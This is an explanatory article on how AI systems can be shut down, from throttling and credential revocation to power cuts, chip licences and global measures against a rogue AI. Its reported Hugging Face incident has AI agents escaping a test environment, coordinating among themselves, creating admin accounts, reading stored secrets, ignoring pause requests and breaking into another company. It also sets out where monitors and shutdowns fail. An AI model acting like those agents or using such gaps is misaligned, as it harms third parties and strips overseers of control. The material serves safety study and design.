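# Shutting down an AI system by disabling its capability instead of destroying its hardware

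## What can be switched off in an AI system

A soft shutdown is any way of stopping an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or reducing what it can do, while leaving its hardware intact. The operators can stop the running program, withdraw people's access to it, let its chips' licences lapse, erase the learned numbers that make up the model, or retrain the model until it loses a particular ability. A physical shutdown stops the system by cutting its power or network lines or destroying the computers. A power cut counts as physical, even though the machines survive it, because it acts on the building's supply and not on the AI system itself.

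Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, companies would disable or throttle several technical processes, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The popular term for disabling an AI system, "kill switch", misleadingly suggests a single button.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) used two language models to sort some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found that the system was not stopped in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational and economic harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agentic systems (AI that takes actions as well as producing text). Sorting by language model is imprecise, but this split gives some reason to start with the technical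 means.

### The parts of a deployed model

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference on AI safety, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. The model is the trained program that predicts, classifies or generates. The system is one or more models plus whatever makes them a usable product, such as an interface or a content filter. Several systems can use the same model. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected partners.

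The core of a model is its weights, the numbers learned in training. They are stored on disk as ordinary files, which people can copy, encrypt, send over a network or delete. Anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model. The files do nothing until a server loads a copy of the weights into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the large amount of arithmetic needed for inference (running a trained model to produce outputs or actions). The model runs from the copy in memory, and the server uses the copy on disk to load the model again after a restart.

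The serving software sits between users and the accelerators. It receives a request, checks the sender's account and quota, passes the text to a server running the model, and returns the answer, often after a filter has screened it. Customers of a commercial service normally have access only to this layer, not to the weights.

*SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, divides an agent into the language model and a "scaffold" of fixed text and code. The scaffold includes the standing instructions that precede every call to the model, and the code that finds tool requests in the model's text and routes them to the right program. When an agent opens a file, for example, the model writes the request and the scaffold carries it out. To act on anyone else's computers, the agent also needs credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that a mail server or cloud provider will accept.

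These parts can belong to different organisations, and Perez warns that stopping the activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Staff at Hugging Face noticed the break-in and ended it, but they did not know who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Hugging Face could defend its own machines, but OpenAI controlled the agents' weights, servers and scaffold.

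### An invented service

A hypothetical operator runs a model with 1 terabyte of weights on 2,000 servers at three sites. Each server has eight accelerators, for a total of 16,000. The eight accelerators in a server together hold one copy of the weights, about 125 gigabytes each. The server's disk caches a second copy so that the server doesn't have to fetch a terabyte over the network every time it restarts. The operator also keeps 12 master and backup copies, ten across the three sites and two off site.

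| Where the copies are | Number |
|---|---|
| In accelerator memory, running | 2,000 |
| Cached on the servers' disks | 2,000 |
| Master and backup copies at the three sites | 10 |
| Backup copies off site | 2 |

That makes 2,000 running and 2,012 stored copies, or 4,012 in total. A real developer would probably have more, since the invented service leaves out checkpoints, which are snapshots saved during training. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that training a leading model usually involves numerous checkpoints and many instances of the weights on different hardware.

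### From throttling to destroyed hardware

Each of these parts can be switched off separately. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to AI incidents, sorted the possible responses into limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities and uses, with full shutdown as the most extreme option. The table below arranges a similar range of options by what remains after each one is used.

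| Option | What the operators do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Cap the number of requests, or slow the chips | The whole system, doing less |
| Blocking users or uses | Close accounts, filter outputs, forbid some applications | The model, in service for everyone else |
| Withdrawing tools and credentials | Revoke an agent's keys and permissions | A model that can write text but not act through those tools |
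| Stopping the model | End every running copy | All stored copies of the weights |
| Letting chip licences lapse | Stop renewing the permission without which a licensed chip will not compute | The weights, and chips that need a new licence |
| Removing one capability | Retrain the model and replace the old version | The other abilities, and any old copy that nobody replaced |
| Erasing the weights | Overwrite every known copy, or destroy the keys that decrypt it | The hardware, and any copy nobody knew about |
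| Cutting power or network lines | Open the breakers or disconnect the cables | Disks, backups and working machines |
| Destroying the hardware | Wreck the chips and disks | Copies kept elsewhere |

Soft shutdown covers every option up to and including erasing the model's weights. Operators can combine these options and apply them selectively. In one scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a company finds that people are using its model to run a destabilisation campaign, so it lowers the hourly prompt limit for all customers except a pre-approved list of safety-critical ones, such as emergency services.

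Many of the milder measures already exist. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared four large providers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) and found that each documents at least part of a sequence: limiting a customer's access, suspending the customer, retiring a model version and closing the platform. He rates this sequence as deployable today against misbehaving users, but only if the company running the model cooperates. He rates none of the twenty mechanisms he surveyed as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

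Throttling can also happen inside the chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes limiting how much fast on-chip memory a program can use and how quickly it can use it, so that AI work slows down by degrees. It argues that switching off the whole chip also disables harmless non-AI work and creates a single point of failure.

### Losing the process, the weights or an ability

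Three different losses hide in the word "off", and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions about safety.

When the operator of the invented service ends the program on all 2,000 servers, the running process and any unsaved work are lost. The 2,012 stored copies are untouched, and each server can reload the model from its own disk. This is called suspension, a soft shutdown that keeps the weights so that the model can start again.

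Deleting the weights has a far larger effect and is harder to do, because all 4,012 copies must be deleted. Anyone with a single remaining copy can make more. Once every copy is gone, the operator no longer has the model, though it may still have the data and code to train another like it.

Capability removal changes a model's weights so that it can no longer do a particular kind of task but otherwise keeps working. The operator must then replace every old copy. A filter blocks the use of an ability but leaves it in the model. For example, after the US government objected to a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the conversation, and reported that it blocked the method in over 99% of cases. Mythos 5, which uses the same model with fewer safeguards, shows how much ability can remain behind such barriers. It is also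 doubtful whether training a model to decline requests counts as capability removal. *Deployment Corrections* notes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of outputs shape the model, steers it away from dangerous answers without directly removing the capability.

### Six questions for any mechanism

A designer or a regulator can put the same six questions to every entry in the table.

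1. What does it stop? It may end one customer's access, an agent's actions, all inference or a single ability.
2. How fast does it work? The clock runs from the decision to the last effect, including the time people need to carry it out.
3. Does it reach every copy? For the invented service that means 2,000 copies if the aim is to stop inference, and 4,012 if the aim is to destroy the model.
4. Does it last? Some measures hold only while the operator maintains them, and some give way to a little retraining.
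5. Can it be undone, by whom and at what cost?
6. Can outsiders check it, or do they have to take the operator's word?

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, and access to the company's other models would continue. That evening, the software developer Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The last answer came just before 9:58 pm, and at 9:59 pm he got an error message recommending another model. He therefore lost access about four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived, though other customers may have lost it earlier or later.

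The suspension was easy to undo, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. It targeted access and did not need to affect any stored copy of the weights. Willison's script could show that his own requests failed, but neither it nor any other test a customer could run would show whether the model was still running inside the company.

### Why leave the hardware intact

One reason to disable an AI system's capability instead of cutting its power is to limit collateral damage. Data centres often run many customers' work side by side, and a power cut stops all of it. Larger physical measures do more damage. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves shutting down power infrastructure for the gravest emergencies and warns that its loss could affect life-support equipment for billions of people. Unlike a power cut, a soft shutdown can spare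 particular users or functions, but it can also cause harm. *Deployment Corrections* observes that withdrawing a model can break the applications that depend on it, which in some industries can lead to deaths. *The Singapore Consensus* adds that after a shutdown, a critical task such as driving has to pass to a specialised system that limits the risk.

Cost is another reason to disable an AI system's capability instead of destroying its hardware. The 16,000 accelerators in the hypothetical service could run a different, harmless model the next day, and destroying them to stop one program would waste that capacity.

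Disabling a system instead of destroying it also preserves evidence. Investigators want the logs, the scaffold and the model in working order so they can learn what went wrong. In the Fable 5 affair, government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards, which they could hardly have done if the model no longer existed.

The affair is also relevant to false alarms. Anthropic reported that every other model it tried could reproduce the one software exploit at issue. This is the account of a company with a commercial interest in the outcome, but the government did lift the order. If the model had been destroyed, lifting the order could not have restored it. People who know they can reverse a mistake are also likely to act sooner on weak evidence, which may be all they have in an emergency.

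The main argument against soft shutdown is that whatever it leaves intact can be used again. An operator under commercial pressure may restart a suspended model too early, or a thief may copy the stored weights. Gruetzemacher states the general rule for an AI that has escaped control: if people relax containment before removing the threat, they are back where they started. Physical destruction, unlike any soft measure, ensures that nobody can run this model or any other on the same chip.

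The objection is weaker than it seems, however, when the concern is one particular model. If the authorities destroyed everything at the invented service's three sites, they would eliminate 4,010 copies of the weights, but the two off-site backups would be enough to restore the model on other computers. Both kinds of shutdown depend on knowing where the copies are. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider shutdown relatively straightforward, technically, while an AI is confined to data centres. They doubt that it is feasible once the AI has spread widely across personal computers, and the measures they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

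## Cutting the power and destroying the hardware

A power cut stops a model without deleting it, because running programs and stored files sit in different kinds of memory. An accelerator's working memory holds each bit as an electric charge, which leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. Without power the contents fade, usually within seconds, though very cold chips hold them for longer. Drives keep stored files without power, because a solid-state drive traps charge in insulated cells and a magnetic drive records bits as the direction of magnetisation.

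If someone cut the power to all three sites of the invented service, the 2,000 running copies would end and the 2,012 stored ones would survive, just as in a suspension. Log entries not yet written to disk would also disappear. The service would stay down only while someone kept the power off. At an assumed reading speed of 5 gigabytes a second, a server needs 200 seconds to load a terabyte from its disk, so the whole service could be running again minutes after the servers restarted.

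### Unplugging chips and servers

An operator can cut the power to some machines and leave it on in the rest of the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists this among the ways a country could show others that its AI chips are idle. AI chips need server racks, cooling and network equipment to run, so an operator could also prove to inspectors that chips are idle by stacking them on a table.

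Each server in the invented service runs one copy, so unplugging a server stops one copy. Unplugging one of its eight accelerators would usually be enough, since the model cannot run with an eighth of its weights missing. The copy could restart on the other seven only if each had room for about 143 gigabytes instead of 125. If unplugging a server takes two minutes, one person would need about 67 hours to unplug all 2,000, and a team of 20 would need three hours and 20 minutes. Remotely switched sockets would cut this to seconds, but an intruder, or the AI itself, might reach the software that controls them.

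The people cutting the power also have to know which servers run the model. Serving software normally redirects requests when a server fails, and many data centres automatically start a replacement on a spare server, so unplugging half the servers may only slow the service down. If the list of servers is accurate, other customers lose little.

### Unplugging a whole site

Opening a site's main breakers is faster and needs no list of servers. But cutting only the line from the public grid would not stop the servers at first, because data centres have backup power. Batteries typically carry the load for a few minutes while generators start, and the generators run for as long as they have fuel. Scher and Thiergart's version of the measure covers both the primary and the backup supply, and they suggest that outsiders could confirm the shutdown from the site's power draw.

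Cutting the power to a data centre also stops everything else in the building, so Scher and Thiergart advise against housing important non-AI computing on the same site. The suddenness can also do harm. Perez observes that even an escalator's stop button can injure riders because it takes effect at once, whereas the shutdown of a process plant has to follow a sequence. Data-centre staff could also follow a sequence, moving other customers' work elsewhere and saving the logs before cutting the power, but the AI would keep running in the meantime.

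Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) add in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an organisation with both the legal authority and the physical access to stop a system may still hesitate because it has no workable substitute for the services that depend on it. They propose keeping independent fallback systems, retaining staff who can work without the AI, and rehearsing the changeover.

### Cutting the network lines

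Cutting a site's network lines ends customers' access, stops agents from reaching outside computers, and prevents any more copies of the weights from leaving over those lines. The machines stay on. In the invented service, all 4,012 copies survive, and the 2,000 running ones could keep running because each server holds a complete model. An agent could also keep working with any files and machines it could reach inside the building. But a model spread across several servers would stop if somebody cut the cables between them.

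Cutting the site's network connection takes other customers offline, but their programs and data survive, so it disrupts them less than a power cut. The operator's engineers also lose remote access, so somebody has to travel to the site to stop the model or collect the logs. The measure fails if even one backup line or wireless link is forgotten.

Isolation may still be enough for the first phase of an emergency. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an escaped AI from neutralising it. Containment allows the AI to survive, as long as it can no longer operate freely anywhere.

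Cutting the network or the power does not reverse what agents have already done. Messages they sent have arrived, and programs they installed on other people's computers may still be running. Sienicki and Sienicki note that switching off the source can prevent further damage, but that the wider process may continue through people and systems that have already acted on its outputs.

### Destroying the equipment

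What happens to the weights depends on which parts people destroy.

| Measure in the invented service | Running copies left | Stored copies left |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug one server | 1,999 | 2,012 |
| Cut the network lines at all three sites | 2,000 | 2,012 |
| Cut all power at all three sites | 0 | 2,012 |
| Destroy only the accelerators | 0 | 2,012 |
| Destroy every server, including its disks | 0 | 12 |
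| Destroy everything at all three sites | 0 | 2 |

Destruction therefore gives a stronger guarantee than a soft method only for the machines themselves, where it requires no trust in software or the operator's promises. Each off-site backup is one terabyte and fits on an ordinary disk. Even if all 16,000 accelerators were destroyed, anyone with that disk and one rented server could run the model again, at one two-thousandth of its former scale. Erasing all 4,012 copies would do more to stop this particular model than destroying the accelerators.

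Destroying hardware removes computing capacity. This matters a great deal when the danger comes from many copies working at once, as in the attack on Hugging Face, which involved 700 agents, according to Perez. Losing capacity matters much less when one copy is enough to do harm, for example by explaining how to make a weapon.

The lost capacity also returns as people buy new chips. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited a forecast that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years. At that pace, new supply would soon make up for three ruined sites. One plan they discuss would therefore pause the production of new AI chips worldwide by targeting the factories, which are few, expensive and fragile.

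### When the AI runs only in known data centres

Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Most of their paper deals with planned halts, but an appendix covers emergency shutdown. Their examples are a data centre running an autonomous AI that has gone rogue, and one running an AI that a malicious person is using for a large cyberattack.

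They consider shutdown relatively straightforward technically while an AI is confined to data centres, but they do not estimate how long it would take or how many people it would need. Backup power and other customers' work would complicate it. Their judgement also depends on the authorities knowing which buildings to switch off, so the appendix begins with finding the hardware, for instance by tracing the AI's internet address. In the optimistic case, the AI has reached only a few data centres, which are easy to locate. In the pessimistic case, many copies run on home computers or on a botnet, a network of machines that an intruder controls without the owners' knowledge, and finding them all could be effectively impossible.

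Governments could prepare for the optimistic case now. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres, or installing controls there, such as kill switches for chips. They give their lowest readiness rating to chips that report their own location and to monitoring or restricting consumer computers. They call these ratings "preliminary best estimates", but if they are roughly right, physical shutdown works best at large sites that governments registered before the emergency and worst on the scattered machines an escaping AI might spread to.

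The appendix therefore includes measures to slow the spread. Cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could verify who their customers are, or at least that they are human, to make it harder for an AI to rent computers or earn money. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains would need their own fail-safes, because an AI could set off cascading failures in them.

Switching off parts of the electrical grid, one of the last resorts in the appendix, would immediately cut power to desktop computers and nearby homes, but data centres with generators would keep running.

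### When copies have spread around the world

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers a scenario in which copies of an AI outside human control are running, or soon will be, all over the world and threaten an imminent catastrophe. Vermeer examines three responses that the United States could conceivably carry out alone, at short notice and on a global scale. He excludes cutting power to data centres, which he treats as a local measure, and military strikes on power stations or computing sites, which would be difficult to extend worldwide.

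The most destructive of the three is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. Nuclear warheads would explode high above the ground, and the pulse would induce damaging voltages in wires and circuits. At the peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts. Each explosion would produce a field above 75% of that peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. These figures are rough because he derived the area from a chart in a 2010 report on the US power grid.

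Even that many explosions might not destroy the right machines. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse. The harm to people is easier to predict. A pulse could cripple power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. An AI that restored itself from backups could end up better off than the people fighting it. Vermeer doubts the option is viable and says cutting the power to a cluster of data centres or a region would likely be better where the authorities can identify specific targets.

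Shutting down the global internet would aim to stop the AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three approaches:

- **The naming system.** This directory translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this perhaps the most tractable target. Most lookups would probably fail after a day, but a capable AI could use numerical addresses directly.
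- **The routing system.** Networks use it to tell each other which addresses they can reach. Halting it would require control over most of the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States.
- **The physical connections.** The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables. Disabling the top 10 to 20 exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Vermeer thinks a complete disconnection in useful time is physically impossible.

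Any of these measures could disrupt finance, traffic control, public safety and other services that rely on the internet. They would only contain the AI, so people would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

The third response is tool AI, meaning narrow systems with little or no independence. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find and remove the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer considers tool AI more likely to work than the other two responses, but highly speculative. A hunter/killer AI might need so much independence to win that people could lose control of it too. Its main advantage is that people could run it on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing power it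 could find. Destroying the data centres first would remove that advantage.

In an analysis he calls preliminary, Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not stop an AI that has spread across the world, so preventing that situation is the top priority. He also urges governments to plan together before a crisis, so that many countries can respond quickly at local, regional and national levels, with less collateral damage than if one country acted alone on a global scale.

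## Stopping the model and cutting off its access

An operator that still controls its own servers can stop a model with a few commands, without cutting the power or disrupting other customers' work. This is the quickest soft shutdown and the easiest to reverse, because every stored copy of the weights remains intact.

The operator of the invented service would take six steps.

| Step | What it ends | What can still happen if the next step fails |
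|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests | New conversations and tasks | Agents already at work carry on, perhaps for hours |
| End running sessions | Conversations and tasks in progress | Programs that agents started elsewhere keep running and using the agents' keys |
| Revoke credentials and tool permissions | Access to mail, files and cloud accounts | Anyone who can reach a server directly can still get answers from the model |
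| Unload the weights from memory | All inference | Each server reloads the model from its own disk |
| Block restarts | The model's return by accident or automation | Services that relied on the model stay down |
| Move dependent services to a backup | Most of the disruption to customers | The backup may do the work badly |

The effect of the first two steps depends on whether a "request" means a single call to the model or a whole session. A person chatting with a model sends one message at a time, but an agent's scaffold calls the model at every step of a task, perhaps thousands of times in an afternoon. If the serving software refuses every call, the agent halts at its next step, but if the software refuses only new sessions, the agent continues until someone ends its session separately.

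Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June 2026. According to 9to5Mac, running sessions would end with an error, and new ones would go to the customer's default model or to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Requests from customers' own software would also return an error.

Ending a session abruptly can leave a file half written or an order half placed. The operator can give agents a short time to save their work, but an agent that is doing harm can use that time to do more of it.

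The operator has to have the block on restarts ready before unloading the weights. Otherwise, automatic restarts could have each server running the model again after 200 seconds, while the operator is still finding out how to switch restarts off. A thorough block sets the permitted number of copies to zero, cancels scheduled jobs and withdraws the servers' permission to open the files that hold the weights.

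### Revoking an agent's credentials

Revoking an agent's credentials works even when the operator cannot reach the agent's process, because a different computer checks them. Suppose an agent is sending fraudulent emails. The mail server checks the agent's key before sending anything, so once somebody cancels the key, the server rejects the agent's requests. The model may keep writing requests, but it can't send any more mail through that account.

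Some companies already sell tools for this, including MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, which offers an "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, it lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it.

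Revocation may not take effect immediately. Many services accept a token, a temporary pass with an expiry time written into it, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid. If the operator cancels a one-hour token after ten minutes, these services may keep accepting it for another 50 minutes. Tokens with shorter lives shorten this delay but need renewing more often.

An operator also cannot cancel credentials that it never issued. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents that attacked Hugging Face used passwords and keys that belonged to Hugging Face's users and were already exposed on the public internet. Only Hugging Face could cancel those. By the time OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, it had already replaced two of them.

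An agent with administrator rights can also create accounts. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The operator therefore has to cancel the accounts on its list and search for any others that no person created.

### Counting confirmations

If a stop command reaches 99.9% of the 2,000 servers in the invented service, two servers miss it. Each of them holds a complete copy of the weights, so the model keeps running at a thousandth of its former scale.

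If each of 2,000 servers has an independent 99.9% chance of receiving the stop command, the chance that all of them receive it is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. For a 99% chance of a complete stop, each server's chance of missing the command could be no more than about five in a million. Sending the command again helps if the failures are random, but a server with a broken management link will miss the second command too.

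The operator therefore has to count confirmations rather than commands sent, since a server may receive a command and fail to carry it out. A useful confirmation reports that the process has ended and the accelerators' memory is empty. The operator should assume that any server that hasn't confirmed is still running. If 1,998 of 2,000 servers confirm, the operator knows which two have not, and a technician who needs two minutes per server can unplug both in four minutes.

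The count of confirmations is reliable only if the inventory lists every server. An unlisted server will not receive the command, and nobody will notice that its confirmation is missing.

### Moving to a backup

Four days after Anthropic suspended its two models, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. The suspension stopped a development project that the technology site ServeTheHome was running on Fable 5, because Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were much less accurate at the work. A backup model can therefore restore a service at a lower quality. Lower quality may only annoy a programmer, but a hospital would need to know in advance which tasks the backup can handle and which have to go to people.

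The backup also needs servers to run on. If 5% of the invented service's traffic comes from hospitals and emergency services, a backup model of the same size as the main one would need about 100 servers to handle it. The operator could keep 100 servers in reserve, or load the backup onto the main model's servers once that model has stopped. The second option is cheaper, but an intruder may have tampered with those servers.

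On 19 July 2026, agents running a different internal model at OpenAI found material that earlier agents had left on a shared system and used it to regain administrator access. Replacing a model does little good if the new model can use credentials the first one stole.

### Detecting and stopping the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full ability. An internal research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to customers, played a smaller part.

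The warning signs began two months earlier. According to OpenAI's report, an agent in training left a message for other agents on a shared internal server on 12 May, and by 26 May agents had gained internet access that OpenAI had not intended. An internal team saw signs of both around that time. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the agents' message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

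On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the shared server, and on 5 July responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

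On 5 July, OpenAI dealt with the server and the credentials but left the model available. It also restarted the tests before its staff understood how the agents had been working together, so new agents could repeat the behaviour.

OpenAI did not detect the attack while it was happening. Its next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned its own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also created another administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

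By 20 July OpenAI had blocked anyone from launching ExploitGym again, and that day it linked its agents to the attack. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving this family of research models was shut down, and the company had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July staff found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. They had therefore missed this checkpoint for six days after reporting the shutdown, an error that an incomplete inventory can cause.

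The times given for the final stop come from OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, investigated the agents' behaviour, but Casar (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, objects that they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. In August, Casar's office (2026) had published a letter asking when OpenAI fully stopped the agents and when it could have done so. OpenAI's published timeline covers much of the first question, but the company did not release the logs that would let others check it.

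Casar also complains that OpenAI let its evaluations continue after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. The company's own account confirms that they continued after the first alert. After the second, the company made repairs before the tests resumed, but the repairs failed.

### The 30-minute review

OpenAI now expects staff to justify letting a model's activity continue after a severe alert, rather than justify pausing it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes monitors that examine a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

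On 27 June the staff had identified real activity and saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a severe alert that turned out to be genuine would lead to a pause unless somebody made an exception. The rule would also have saved time on 19 July. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behaviour. Even if the notice and the review had each taken a full 30 minutes, a pause would have been due by 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

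Agents can still do a lot in half an hour. If an agent takes one action every five seconds, it takes 360 in that time, and 700 such agents take 252,000. OpenAI is therefore working on a system that would end a test if the people it pages do not respond quickly. It is also developing tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, workload or test, so that responders do not have to find each run individually.

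OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It told Casar and his fellow Democrat Doris Matsui much the same in a letter, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). For now, people still make the decision to shut a system down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). Whether they should hand that decision to a machine depends as much on who should have the authority as on engineering.

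An automatic stop would remove the delay after an alert, but it cannot help if no alert comes. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used lessons from this incident to improve how its monitors detect such behaviour. Axios reports less encouraging results from Anthropic, whose monitoring missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten.

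### Stopping an agent through what it reads

Hugging Face could not end OpenAI's processes or unload its weights. But a website under attack by somebody else's agent controls the text that the agent reads there. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) uses a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test whether such text can make a misbehaving agent stop.

They distinguish an internal kill switch, which changes the agent or the software that runs it, from an external one, which acts only through the agent's surroundings. An operator's stop works whether or not the model cooperates, because it ends the process. An external text signal works only if the model reads the text and stops in response. Anyone who controls a page can use such a signal, but the people running the agent can change how the model responds to it. Ansari writes more generally that further training can remove safeguards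 built into a model, while controls on the surrounding platform can survive it.

KILLBENCH uses web agents, which browse sites and act on them. Lee and colleagues began with 25 harmful requests from an existing benchmark, covering areas such as harassment and cybercrime. Models tended to refuse these before reaching the stop signal, so the researchers disguised each request in ten ways. They added 30 requests in three less blatant areas, such as collecting personal data, and disguised those too, for a total of 550 harmful tasks on seven websites. They also used 250 harmless tasks to test whether the signal would stop legitimate agents.

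They put the signal on the second page that each agent visited. It took one of four forms:

- a direct command to stop
- a string of characters that software had optimised to provoke a refusal
- a legal warning citing real laws
- AutoGuard, a hidden text that an algorithm had refined to lead the model to conclude for itself that it should stop

The agents ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. Some could read only text, some could also process images, and some had been told in advance to ignore any stop signal on a page. Another agent ran on a version of Qwen with its safety training removed.

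The main score leaves out agents that refused before they saw the signal. If K is the share of all trials in which the agent stopped as soon as it met the signal, and I is the share in which it refused beforehand, the score is K / (1 − I). Suppose that, of 100 agents, 40 refuse at the outset, 45 stop at the signal, five stop later and ten finish the harmful task. The score is then 0.45 / (1 − 0.40), or 75%. Without the correction, the score would be only 45%, even though three-quarters of the agents that saw the signal stopped at once.

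A second measure, the fall in the success rate on harmless tasks divided by K, captures the harm to legitimate users. If the signal in this example cut that success rate from 60% to 33%, the result would be 0.27 / 0.45, or 0.6. A signal that stopped every agent would score perfectly on the first measure but be useless on a public website, because it would shut out legitimate agents too.

None of the four signals stopped agents reliably, and success varied strongly with the underlying model. All four also stopped harmless agents. The direct command stopped them as readily as harmful ones, because an agent can obey it without judging whether its task is harmful. The optimised string did not work on models other than the one it had been tuned on. Lee and colleagues present all four as baselines for further research, not as defences ready for use.

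Real attacks would be harder to stop than those in KILLBENCH, where every agent that did not refuse at the outset saw the signal. A real agent might never open the page containing it, or its software might cut the text before the model read it. The researchers therefore treat their rates as an upper bound. Even a successful signal leaves the process, credentials and weights in place, so whoever runs the agent can restart it with a filter that removes the signal.

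OpenAI's extracts from the Hugging Face attack show the same unreliability in an unplanned setting. Some agents waited when another agent asked them to in writing, while others ignored requests to pause. One agent stopped because it doubted that its actions were authorised, then resumed when another agent told it to go ahead.

External signals also conflict with defences against hijacking. Attackers can hijack an honest agent by hiding instructions in web pages, and a text kill switch uses the same channel. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If that training succeeds, agents will be harder to hijack, but the owner of a website may also have more difficulty stopping an agent that is attacking it.

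## Chips that work only with a current licence

To stop a model by command or by pulling a plug, someone has to reach the machines it runs on. Nobody can do that when a smuggler has sold the chips to an unknown buyer. A dead man's switch still works in such cases because the system halts by itself unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. Many trains have a similar device, a pedal or handle that applies the brakes if the driver collapses and releases it.

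James Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building an off-switch into AI chips. He reasons that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. A dead man's switch instead disables a chip unless its licence is renewed. Shielding and isolation don't prevent this, because they also block the renewals.

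The permission is an operating licence, a small piece of signed data that lets the chip do a limited amount of computing. This licence is unrelated to the export licence that allows a company to ship the chip abroad (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*).

### How Petrie's off-switch works

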